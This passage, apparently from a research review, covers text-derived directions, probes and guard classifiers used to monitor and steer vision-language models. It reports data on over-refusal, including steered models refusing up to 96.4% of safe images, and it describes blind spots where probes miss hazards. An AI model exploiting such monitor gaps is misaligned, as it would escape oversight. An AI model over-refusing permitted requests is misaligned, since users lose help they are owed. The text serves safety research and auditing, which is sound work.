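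Lee, Kwon and colleagues show that a strong enough penalty of this kind merges φ and ψ into the direction halfway between them, which makes reconstruction worse. They instead train separate dictionaries and then match the features that tend to be active on the same pairs. On CLIP, the matched dictionaries found the right caption for 16.0% of COCO images, compared with 7.1% for a dictionary trained with the group-sparse penalty, and had lower reconstruction error. On ImageNet, the group-sparse dictionary did slightly better, correctly naming the object in 26.6% of photographs, compared with 25.1% for the matched dictionaries.

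In both accounts, training for reconstruction alone encourages separate features for text and images. The accounts differ on how much sharing a better method could recover without distorting the directions, which depends on the angle between the text and image directions. At 61 degrees, a shared feature loses a noticeable part of the signal, so the split is at least partly a property of CLIP-style spaces.

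These results come mainly from dual encoders. In a language model that accepts images, image and text tokens pass through the same layers, which may bring their directions closer together. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained dictionaries on image and text tokens inside the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They describe features that respond to both image regions and passages of text, and argue that the two modalities share some features. One could test whether the 61-degree figure applies to such a model by training separate dictionaries on its image and text positions and measuring the angles for the same 65 categories.

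### Different circuits for the same task

A circuit is a small set of model components that is enough to carry out a task. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared circuits in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B for five tasks that can be posed in either text or images. In the counting task, for example, the model had to count the bananas in a list of words or in an image. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

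They estimated how much each attention head and feed-forward neuron contributed at each position, and kept the highest-scoring ones. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations of all other components with activations from a prompt with a different answer. They then calculated

faithfulness = (L_circuit − L_none) / (L_full − L_none)

where L is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, L_full comes from the whole model, and L_none from replacing every component. For each task, they took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. On average it contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images.

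The text and image circuits shared 18% of their components, after correction for chance. The overlap was close to zero at the positions of the list or picture, 12% at the words of the question, and 38% at the last position, where the model answers. Judging how low these figures are requires comparing them with the overlap between two circuits found for the same text task from different examples. Even those circuits might differ, because a model may have several components that do the same job, and a search for a small circuit could pick different ones each time.

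Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether components of the text and image circuits were interchangeable. Faithfulness stayed high when they swapped the question components or the answer components, so different components were doing similar jobs. But when they swapped the components at the positions of the list or picture, faithfulness dropped to the level of random components, so the main difference was in how the models processed the list or picture itself.

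At those positions, image activations gradually became more like the matching text activations in later layers, but by then the model had already moved much of the information to later positions. To make the text-like activations available sooner, the researchers copied image activations from a later layer into an earlier one and ran the model again, a method called back-patching. With the best pair of layers for each case, this raised accuracy on image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about a third of the gap between image and text performance.

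Similar back-patching on the text versions gave smaller gains than on images in about 79% of cases, so extra processing and chance gains from searching for the best layers probably don't fully explain the improvement on images. That improvement varied widely, from 0.3 points for facts in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 for mood in Pixtral. Late image activations seem to be in a form that earlier layers can use, but the model normally produces them too late to benefit fully.

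### Facts edited in text

Another way to test for shared computation is to change a fact that a model states in text and see whether its pictures change too. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of three models so that they would complete a sentence with a new fact, for example that apples are blue. The researchers then asked the models for a picture of an apple without mentioning its colour. They tested 2,971 such edits and used another model to judge whether the pictures showed the new fact.

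The table shows success rates (%) for PMET, one of their three editing methods. For the last column, the edited model first wrote out the information it had about the subject, and this text became part of the picture prompt.

| Model | Text | Picture | Picture after writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2 | 9.7 | 28.3 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3 | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2 | 11.4 | 16.0 |

With the same model and editing method, the text score is 76.3% and the picture score is 18.5%. The abstract instead contrasts the 18.5% with a text score of about 92%, which comes from a different model and editing method.

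Most edits therefore failed to appear in pictures, but not all of this failure is due to switching from text to images. The text score is based only on the first token the model writes after the exact sentence used for the edit. For attributes such as colour, this score fell by roughly 70% when the prompt placed the object in an ordinary scene. An edit that doesn't carry over to a different sentence is unlikely to carry over to a picture. Some facts, such as who created a work, are also hard to draw.

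The design of these models also matters. In each of them, a language model processes the prompt and passes its activations to a separate diffusion network that makes the picture, although the models are often called unified. Gao and colleagues edited only the language model. In Ovis-U1, a fixed projection between the two networks appears to weaken the effect of an edit further, and Ovis-U1 gained most from writing the fact out first. The diffusion network may also have learned separately that apples are usually red. Repeating the test on UniAR or Emu3.5, where the edited weights would also generate the image tokens, would show whether shared weights help.

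### Tracing a circuit from picture to answer

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, followed individual features through Gemma 3 4B. For each layer, they used text and images to train a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the layer's feed-forward block, so its features show what the block computes. They then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and manually grouped features with similar roles.

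Yang and colleagues found features that combined visual and semantic content only from about layer 20 of 34. Earlier features mostly belonged to one modality. Some visual features remained separate even in high layers, where the same features responded to sea otters, seals and beavers, which look alike. For a picture of the sum "1+2", intermediate layers contained visual features for the numeral 3, as if part of the calculation were done visually. The researchers caution that it is hard to tell whether such features help compute the result or only represent it.

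Researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". When they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated those for Earth, both the later features and the answer changed to Earth. This shows that later computation depends on the visual features. However, the study covers one model and relies on human judgement to identify the circuits, so layer 20 is a rough estimate.

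This is compatible with the alignment Wybitul and colleagues found at layer 1 of the same model, since a small component along a word's direction is enough for their test. Transcoder features also describe what the feed-forward blocks compute, while the layer 1 result is about directions in the residual stream.

### How a shared direction can coexist with separate circuits

Two circuits can have no components in common and still write to the same direction, because every component adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose one set of components detects the word "dog" and adds a·d to the stream, where d is the direction for dogs. Another set detects a muzzle and fur in a picture and adds b·d. If d has length 1 and m is everything else in the activation, then

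h = m + (a + b) d

h · d = m · d + a + b

A later component that reads h · d responds to a dog in either text or an image. If the text and image circuits share two such components and each has eight others of its own, they overlap in 2 of 18 components, or 11%, even though both use the direction d.

The components that read the direction may also differ between text and images. This would explain why the question components in Nikankin and colleagues' experiment were interchangeable despite having little overlap. If both sets read the same directions, either can use information from a list or a picture. This is an inference, because the swap doesn't identify those directions.

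This also helps explain why steering worked and edits failed. Steering adds d itself, so anything that reads d will respond. Editing a fact changes what some components add when they process a particular subject, but doesn't change any other components that supply the same information for images. The two kinds of experiment used different models, so architecture could also account for part of the difference.

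A direct test would combine both methods in one model by computing d from text, removing it at the words of the question, and measuring accuracy on matching text and image tasks. The control would remove a random direction with as much energy. If accuracy fell on both kinds of task, the two circuits would depend on the same direction, even if they had few components in common. If it fell only on the text tasks, the image circuit would be using something else.

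## Safety directions learned from text, tested on images and video

Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests using examples, and unsafe images are harder to collect than unsafe text. If a refusal direction learned from text also worked on images and video, developers would need far fewer unsafe images. D'Incà and colleagues found that such a direction responds strongly to both safe and unsafe images, and they tested whether a simple correction makes it usable.

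### Amplifying a model's tendency to refuse

They computed the direction d from sets of 100 harmful and 100 harmless text prompts, then steered the model with

h′ = h + α (h · d) d

where d has length 1. Ordinary steering pushes every input the same way, but this formula enlarges whatever component is already there. With α = 1, a component of 3 along d becomes 6, and a component of −3 becomes −6. If dangerous pictures had positive components and harmless ones had negative components, the formula would push them in opposite directions.

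Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL 3.5 8B were asked to caption safe and unsafe images from the ViSU dataset. When steered with α = 1, they refused unsafe images more often than safe ones at the vast majority of layers. The task was the same for every image, so its wording is unlikely to explain the difference. But part of the difference existed before steering, when the models refused 11% to 18% of the unsafe images and less than 1% of the safe ones.

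At some layers, steering also made the models refuse safe images. The worst case was layer 10 of Gemma 3, where the model refused 96.4% of them. Raising α made Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 refuse more of both safe and unsafe images, while Gemma 3 already did worse on safety at α = 2.

This happens because the activation for an image tends to have a positive component along d, the direction of refusal, whatever the image shows. The formula enlarges that component.

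### Subtracting the average image

To estimate this common component, D'Incà's team gave each model randomly coloured images with no content and averaged the activations. They then subtracted the average, m, from the activation of each real image. They used 128 coloured images for the main results, but eight gave nearly the same refusal rates.

The separation score for unsafe and safe images had been negligible, but it rose in all three models after the subtraction. In Gemma 3, unsafe images then lay towards the refused text prompts and safe images towards the answered ones. Subtracting one vector from every activation can't change their order along d, but it makes zero a better threshold, because zero now falls roughly between safe and unsafe images.

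The full method, MARS, relies on that threshold. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it amounts to

h′ = h + r d, if (h − m) · d > 0

h′ = h, otherwise

The step length r is the distance from the centred activation to the nearer of two averages, one for refused text prompts and one for answered ones. Setting r this way should keep the steered activation close to the region that the text prompts cover. The projection determines only whether to steer. D'Incà and colleagues describe the method as needing no explicit classification step, though this check on the projection is in effect a classifier with its threshold at zero.

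They also used no unsafe images to choose the layer. They used a second set of text prompts to check that the direction stayed the same and still separated harmful from harmless prompts, and that harmless prompts stayed well away from the boundary. The chosen layers were between 22 and 26.

### Results on images and video

The table shows the percentages of safe and unsafe ViSU images that each model refused to caption, with safe images first. The last column gives accuracy on MMMU-Pro before and after steering with the full method.

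| Model | No steering | MARS without centring | Full MARS | MMMU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 | 26.5 → 26.6 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 | 34.8 → 34.8 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 | 36.5 → 36.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 97.9 | 2.2 / 78.5 | 39.3 → 39.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 / 22.9 | 5.3 / 66.4 | 0.6 / 51.1 | 35.6 → 24.5 |

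Molmo2 gives the clearest evidence of transfer. Without centring, the model refused nearly everything, so the push alone doesn't make it refuse unsafe images more than safe ones. With centring, it refused 68.1% of unsafe images and 7.3% of safe ones, so the text direction can separate many of the unsafe images from the safe ones. In Qwen3-VL, the direction already separated the two groups fairly well without centring, and centring mainly reduced refusals of both.

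Even with the full method, the models captioned between 21% and 57% of the unsafe images. An earlier text-based steering method, AdaSteer, raised refusal of unsafe images by at most 4.4 percentage points in any of the five models. The study did not test random directions, but there is no reason to expect a random direction to select unsafe images.

MMMU-Pro accuracy barely changed in four models but fell by almost a third in Qwen3.5. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal. But Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of safe images in the captioning test, so a low refusal rate there doesn't guarantee that steering leaves other abilities intact.

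The method also needed no video data. On a benchmark of 2,264 unsafe videos with accompanying text, the refusal rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL and from 26.2% to 78.2% in Qwen3.5, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5. The test had no matching set of safe videos, so the increases could partly reflect the models refusing more often in general.

The direction worked to some extent even in LLaVA 1.5, which refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text prompts. The direction computed from those refusals raised the model's refusal rate on unsafe images by 28.1 percentage points, from almost zero.

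### What a reading at the final token can show

All these readings come from the last token of the prompt. They show that an unsafe picture and a harmful text prompt can leave the model in a similar state just before it answers, but the activations at the image positions may not contain the refusal direction. The model could detect a weapon with purely visual features and turn the result into a tendency to refuse only at the end.

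The steering results don't settle this either, because the method steers at every prompt position and at the first generated token. A better test would place the picture before the question, read d at the image positions, and compare the AUROC there with the AUROC at the last token. A low AUROC at the image positions would mean that a monitor using this direction has to run just before the model answers, and can't identify which part of the picture caused the alarm.

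Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for individual neurons that contribute to refusal in ten vision-language models. They found 48 to 130 per model for harmful text, but at most nine for harmful images. About five directions captured the safety signal for text, while the signal for images needed at least 50. This suggests that a single text direction can carry only part of what a model represents about dangerous images. However, they read activations at the last token, so they could have missed neurons that detect danger at the image positions.

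Some of the observed refusals depended on text in the pictures. When the accompanying question was neutral, InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of harmful pictures but 89.2% of pictures containing harmful text, so such text can also distort tests of a safety direction.

### An image with no content

Centring treats the lean towards refusal as an error in the reading, but an image can also change what a model does. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in total. They sent the models 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, with and without a blank image.

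They used signal detection theory to separate how well a model tells the two kinds of request apart from how readily it refuses. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, then

separation = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A lower threshold means more refusals overall. With text alone, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of harmful requests and 40.0% of harmless ones. With the blank image, it refused 96.8% and 74.1%. Its threshold fell by 0.73, and its separation also fell, from 1.53 to 1.19.

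The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in ten and less strict in seven. In most settings, an ordinary photograph had about the same effect as the blank image. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings that allowed a useful comparison.

The shift occurred even when the image came after the request and so could not affect the activations at the request's words. In five models, the researchers also computed a refusal direction with a method developed for text models and measured the activations along it at the last token. In three models, this measurement rose or fell with refusal. In the other two, refusal changed but the measurement did not, so a monitor based on this direction would have missed the change.

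They also measured the average change that the blank image made to the last token's activation in Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding this change to the activations for 100 harmless text-only requests raised the number of refusals from 44 to 65, while a random direction of the same size had no clear effect. The change caused by an image can therefore affect the model's answer. MARS removes this change only when deciding whether to steer. It then steers the original activation, so any effect the image has on refusals remains.

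Zhang and colleagues reject the conclusion of Li and colleagues that refusal depends primarily on the text request, but the two sets of results may be compatible. The request can be the main reason why a model refuses one prompt and answers another, while the presence of an image changes how strict the model is with all prompts. Such a change would be hard to see in the experiment by Li and colleagues, because eight of the ten models refused over 90% of the harmful requests as text alone, and the same shift changes the refusal rate less when it is near 100%. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations on a normal curve raises a refusal rate of 50% to 69%, but raises a rate of 93.3% to only 97.7%.

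### Recognising harm and refusing

Models that reliably refuse explicitly harmful text are less likely to respond safely when the danger comes from an image. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless as text but become dangerous when combined with an image. In a pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text expressed the danger, compared with 53.3% when the image did.

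They then examined 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37%, the model did not address the risky part of the input. In the other 63%, it addressed that part but raised no safety concern. In one case, the user asked for tips on changing the parts of a "mechanical item", and the model identified the item as a firearm and gave advice without mentioning the risk of doing so. Written answers are limited evidence, but these suggest that the model more often recognized the risky content without connecting it to danger than missed it altogether.

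The team also compared pairs of requests that had the same unsafe image and the same intent, but one was worded explicitly and the other innocently. The two requests' activations were close together on an axis for general meaning but clearly apart on one for refusal. In these cases, the position on the refusal axis depended heavily on the wording.

Harmful words received 16.23% of the model's attention to text, while harmful parts of images received 2.98% of its attention to the image. These percentages aren't directly comparable. An image usually has many more tokens than a short question, so each token would receive a smaller share even if the model attended to all of them equally.

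Xiao and colleagues took the average activation for explicit harmful text and subtracted the average for risky image requests that the model failed to refuse. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it more likely to refuse risky image requests, and at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B the effect was much larger on these than on harmless ones. After they refined the direction on 300 risky and 217 harmless image–text examples, unsafe responses fell from 46.7% to 19.8% on a benchmark not used for the refinement. The result supports some sharing between text and images, but the direction isn't text-only, because they used image data to compute and refine it.

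Recognising harm and deciding to refuse can also involve different directions. An earlier study of text models, which Zhang and colleagues build on, found a signal for harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and a separate one for refusal at the last token of the whole input. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found internal signs that text models recognise harm even when they don't refuse.

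D'Incà and colleagues' direction probably mixes recognising harm with deciding to refuse, because they compared harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. Suppose that recognising harm adds a vector p to the activation and deciding to refuse adds q. The direction, which is the difference of means, is then p + q. If p and q have the same length, a picture that the model recognises as harmful but doesn't refuse gets the same score along this direction as a harmless picture that it refuses by mistake.

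Separating p from q requires the other two combinations, harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses. Comparing the refused prompts that are harmful with those that are harmless would give p, and comparing the harmful prompts that the model refuses with those it answers would give q. One could then test each direction on images. If p separated unsafe from safe images but q did not, the model would detect the danger without becoming more likely to refuse.

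Counting refusals doesn't show whether a model recognised what was wrong with a request. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions that the accompanying pictures could not answer, and sorted refusals by the reason given. Adding a general instruction to refuse requests that should not be answered, without saying which, raised refusal by 18 to 41 percentage points for the same pictures and questions. D'Incà and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot", so their rates have the same limitation. In one of their examples, the steered model explained that a bird in a video appeared to be in distress. In others, it refused without giving a reason.

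### Filters that read a model's internal states

Instead of steering a model, a developer can train a classifier on its activations and block the inputs that it flags. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, first looked for the layer where matching inputs from two modalities were most alike compared with mismatched ones. For text activations aᵢ and image or audio activations bᵢ, they computed

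U = average of cos(aᵢ, bᵢ) − average of cos(aᵢ, bⱼ) for i ≠ j

U was highest at layer 22 of 28 for images and captions in Molmo-7B, and at layer 21 of 32 for speech and transcripts in LLaMA-Omni 8B. For each model, the activations at that layer were averaged over all tokens, and a small neural network was trained to classify the averages as harmful or harmless.

The image classifier averaged 88.3% accuracy on 11 benchmarks, and the audio classifier averaged 93.1% on nine. Each classifier was trained on the same modality it was tested on, so these scores aren't evidence that a probe trained only on text transfers to images or audio. The image classifier learned from 3,024 harmful and 517 harmless pairs of images and questions. The audio classifier learned from written prompts converted to speech by software, so the harm was in the words rather than the voice.

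The image scores are also weak evidence about false alarms, because Verma and colleagues describe all the image benchmarks as collections of harmful inputs. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on them. The harmless training examples came from a different collection than the harmful ones, so the classifier may have learned differences between the collections. The lowest audio score, 82.0%, came from a benchmark that does include harmless examples. Verma and colleagues could test transfer directly by training the classifier on the written prompts and applying it to the spoken versions in the same model.

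Later filters also used image data for training, but this doesn't guarantee a more reliable filter on a new collection. SALLIE, the detector that needed a new threshold on Gemma-4-E2B, learned from both text and images. D'Incà and colleagues compared their method with SASA, a classifier trained on multimodal safety data that replaces unsafe answers with a fixed refusal. On ViSU, SASA refused 90.0% of unsafe images in Gemma 3 but also 71.1% of safe ones. In Qwen3-VL, it refused only 20.1% of unsafe images, compared with 78.5% for the text direction.

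*OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, December 2025) presents a separate guard model with the same name as the filter by Verma and colleagues. This model checks inputs itself instead of reading another model's activations. Zhu, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on more than 210,000 examples of text, images, video and audio. The guard model labels an input as safe or unsafe, names the type of violation and explains its decision. The 7-billion-parameter version had an average F1 score of 77.2% on text and 74.9% on images. On the two audio benchmarks, it scored 43.7% and 87.8%, with the higher score on written prompts converted to speech.

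Zhu and colleagues also trained versions that each left out one modality, then tested each version on the modality it had left out. Across text, images and video, F1 averaged 79.4% when the modality was left out of training and 81.8% when it was included. For audio, F1 was 65.1% when left out and 64.6% when included. This is evidence that safety training carries over between modalities, but the training changed the whole model and used three modalities at a time. Qwen2.5-Omni could already process all four modalities and had an F1 of 56.3% on the image benchmarks before this training, so transfer can't explain the whole score on a modality left out.

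## What an audit with text-only probes can establish

Auditors of multimodal models usually have far more labelled text than labelled images or recordings, so building probes from text and running them on everything the model processes is an attractive option. How the auditor uses the readings determines what these probes can establish.

One use of text-only probes is to find leads, which are inputs or conversations that a person then checks. Another is to raise alarms in deployment, for example by blocking a request as soon as a reading crosses a threshold. An auditor may also want to certify that something is absent, such as forged documents in a collection of scans, because no probe responded.

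### What each use takes for granted

The table lists five premises and how far each use depends on them.

| Premise | Leads | Alarms | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept has a direction in text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Images or recordings of it raise the reading | In some cases | In most cases | In nearly all cases |
| A threshold set on text gives the same error rates | No | Yes | Yes |
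| The model's behaviour depends on this direction | No | Only for alarms about behaviour | Yes |
| Everything relevant has a counterpart in text | No | No | Yes |

Certifying pictures as harmless is the most demanding use of a probe because nobody checks a low reading. If the probe flags a picture, someone can look at it and correct a mistake, but if it doesn't, only the audit's assumptions support the claim that the picture is harmless.

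An auditor who uses a probe trained only on text could wrongly certify that no scan in a collection leads a model to help with fraud, and any one of several failures could cause the error. The probe may have learned something other than fraud from the text. Scans of forged cheques may not raise its reading, or may not raise it enough to reach the threshold. The model may help with fraud through directions the probe doesn't read. Or the only sign of forgery may be a slightly wrong watermark, for which nobody built a probe because no text describes it.

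A probe can be much less reliable and still provide leads. One that responds to only a few forged cheques is useful if it helps a person find them, and that person can start with the highest readings without setting a threshold.

### An illustrative count of alarms

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are harmful. On text, a probe detects 90% of harmful inputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On images, it detects 60% and wrongly flags 10%. The table shows how much this change matters with these invented numbers.

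| | At the text rates | At the image rates |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful images flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless images flagged | 99 | 990 |
| All flags | 189 | 1,050 |
| Share of flags that are right | 48% | 6% |
| Harmful images missed | 10 | 40 |

Even at the rates measured on text, about half of the flags are wrong, because harmless images are 99 times as common as harmful ones. At the rates measured on images, an automatic filter would block 990 harmless images and 60 harmful ones.

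The same probe could still provide leads for a reviewer. Nearly 6% of the images it flags are harmful, compared with 1% of the whole collection, so checking flagged images finds harmful ones almost six times as fast as checking at random. At a minute per image, reviewing all the flagged images would take 17.5 hours instead of just over three.

The probe can't be used to certify unflagged images as harmless at either set of rates. At the image rates, 40 of the 8,950 unflagged images are harmful, so screening reduces the share of harmful images only from 1% to 0.45%.

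### Thresholds that fail between two collections of text

A probe's threshold can fail on text alone. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four text models, using XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Both kinds contain alarming words. For example, one prompt is about how to kill a Python process and another is about how to kill a person. Tsatsos then applied the probes to OR-Bench, which contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful.

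At the threshold where the probes caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, they caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench. Overfitting may explain part of this drop, since the probes were trained on XSTest and probes tend to give their own training examples more extreme scores. At the default threshold, an estimated probability of harm of one half, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a test on ordinary instructions alone would have made the false-alarm rate look very low.

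The probes also ranked prompts less accurately on OR-Bench. Their AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on XSTest prompts of types left out of training, but between 0.67 and 0.84 on OR-Bench. A classifier that used only the characters in the prompt, with no access to the model, scored 0.64 on OR-Bench, only 0.03 below the weakest of the four probes.

Changing the model worsened the ranking less than changing the prompts did. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two successors trained further from the original model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03. The threshold was less stable, and in the successors trained on another model's reasoning, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. An auditor therefore has to recheck the threshold after a model update even if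 the AUROC hasn't changed.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) attributes such failures to probes learning superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. According to Tsatsos, the patterns were trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, and classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes. The models themselves did much better when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, with at least 96.5% accuracy on the four datasets tested.

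A probe that had mostly learned how harmful requests are worded would have little to respond to in a photograph, which has no wording. Comparing the probe with a word-count classifier on text would reveal this weakness before anyone collects an image.

### Hazards that a model recognises but judges safe

Even a direction that works well across modalities may track the model's verdict instead of the facts. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and have opposite safety labels. In 57 text pairs, the image stays the same and one word of the request changes, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at a cliff edge. In 60 image pairs, the request stays the same and a small region of the picture changes. For example, a traffic light turns red. Three vision-language models had to answer whether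 each combination was safe.

The results support two of the premises. At the layer where the verdict reaches the last token, the direction computed from text pairs had a cosine of 0.92 with the one computed from image pairs, about as high as between directions computed from two halves of the same kind of pair. Either direction could change verdicts on the other kind of pair. Removing the direction around that layer left at most 28% of the difference between safe and unsafe verdicts, while removing random directions left at least 92%. The verdict therefore depends on a direction shared by evidence from words and from pictures.

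However, every text pair also includes an image, so this direction isn't text-only. One could test a text-only direction by describing the scenes in words, computing the direction from those descriptions and applying it to the image pairs. The models were also answering an explicit question about safety, which ordinary users seldom ask.

The more serious limit is that the probe repeats the model's mistakes. The models classified 78 unsafe images as safe, but in 61 of these cases they correctly answered a separate question about the changed detail, such as whether the traffic light was red. Across all pairs, a probe on the final layer's last token separated safe from unsafe inputs about as well as the model's own answer did; their AUROCs differed by at most 0.03.

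When a model recognised a hazard but judged both pictures in the pair safe, the unsafe picture still moved the last token towards "unsafe", but only 13% to 24% as far as in pairs the model judged correctly. A more sensitive threshold might catch some of these cases. However, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues measured the movement against a matching safe picture, which an auditor doesn't have in deployment. Without it, a movement this small could be hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between pictures.

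In the misjudged pairs, activations at the changed region of the image moved as far as they did in correctly judged pairs, but activations at the words after the image moved only 9% to 20% as far. The loss therefore happened mainly between the image and those words. Probing the image positions might reveal hazards that a probe at the last token misses, but the direction used at those positions came from image pairs, so an auditor with only text wouldn't have it.

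The wording of the request is another source of error, because it strongly affected the refusal readings in experiments by Xiao and colleagues. An auditor who tested a refusal probe only with blunt requests would therefore underestimate how often it misses innocently worded ones.

### Harm that exists only in a combination

Some harmful content has no single harmful part for a probe to detect. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) introduces MuPHI, a benchmark in which harmless pictures and the harmless captions written on them can be harmful together. In one example, the caption "look like a million bucks" makes a picture of banknotes coming out of a machine suggest counterfeiting. Harmless versions use the same picture with a different phrase, so a probe can't tell the versions apart by the picture alone or by the presence of writing.

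The benchmark has 659 harmful and 971 harmless items. Six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters scored between 45.9% and 67.3% on macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes), where chance is 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 81.1%. In a sample of 96 items, a language model judged that at least 87.5% of the open models' explanations described the picture and the text adequately, but that only 52% to 76% identified why the combination was harmful. For the banknote picture, one model correctly described the picture and the text but concluded that the text was a humorous reference to money.

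Saha and colleagues didn't study activations, so what follows about probes is inference. If a model never connects the banknotes with the phrase, a counterfeiting direction learned from text has nothing to detect. Directions for "money" and "compliment" may respond correctly, but they also respond to harmless pictures. An auditor could train a classifier on several such readings together, but would need examples of harmful combinations.

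Text-only probes are also likely to miss visual and acoustic properties that people rarely put into words. A property without a common name, such as an unusual texture or a faint pattern added to mislead the model, is unlikely to be on an auditor's list of text concepts. Even a concept with a familiar name may lack a usable direction, since text vectors for left and right fail to steer even text.

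A similar objection applies to probes used only on text. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) examines the 171 emotion directions that Anthropic derived from stories about characters feeling particular emotions. These probes can't detect anything at right angles to all 171 directions. In a hypothetical model with 8,000 dimensions, a random direction would have on average only about 2% of its squared length in the space the 171 directions span. Important directions aren't random, so the real share could be much higher, but adding more emotions to the list wouldn't show how much still lies outside that space.

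### Reconstruction error as a warning

An auditor may be able to check a dictionary's coverage without labels by measuring its reconstruction error. In the frozen Gemma model that Venhoff and colleagues studied, for example, this error would be a reason not to use a text dictionary on images before about layer 18.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the error with the features that are active. Their score for an activation x is

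F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

where x̂ is the reconstruction, s the median error on the dictionary's training data, zᵢ the strength of feature i, and pᵢ the share of training examples on which that feature was active. With natural logarithms, a feature active on one example in 1,000 adds about 6.9 times its strength, while one active on half of the examples adds nothing. The score therefore rises when an input is hard to rebuild or activates rare features.

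The tests used text. In a small model trained on simple stories, a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of the words lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 66.7% to 51.0%, and more features became active as typos increased. The method also flagged successful attempts to get around the model's safety training.

In layers where the dictionary fits images badly, a score calibrated on text would probably be high for almost every picture. This would be a useful warning about the layer but wouldn't identify the pictures that need attention. Recalibrating on ordinary pictures would make unusual ones stand out, but a high score would then mean only that a picture is unusual, and the dictionary might describe the ordinary pictures just as badly.

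A dictionary can have a low reconstruction error and still miss a concept, so a low error is weaker evidence that the dictionary works than a high error is that it fails. Suppose that an activation has a squared length of 100, and that the component for a dangerous concept has a length of 1. A dictionary that reconstructs everything except this component has an error of only 1% but loses the concept completely. Kravets and colleagues trained an adapter until images were about as easy to reconstruct as text, but in more than a third of the images, none of the three strongest features matched anything in the picture. On Imagenette, a small collection of photographs, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.998 for a linear classifier on the original activations, but at most 0.897 for combinations of dictionary features. The classifier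 had more help from labels, so the comparison isn't even, but the features still missed information that was easy to read from the activations.

The pattern of active features may be a better warning than the error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compared each picture's features with the average for the class an image classifier had assigned it. For a vision transformer, the average AUROC across eight collections of unfamiliar pictures was 0.924. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, 26% of unfamiliar ones also passed. The dictionaries came from images, so the method would need testing with a text dictionary in a language model.

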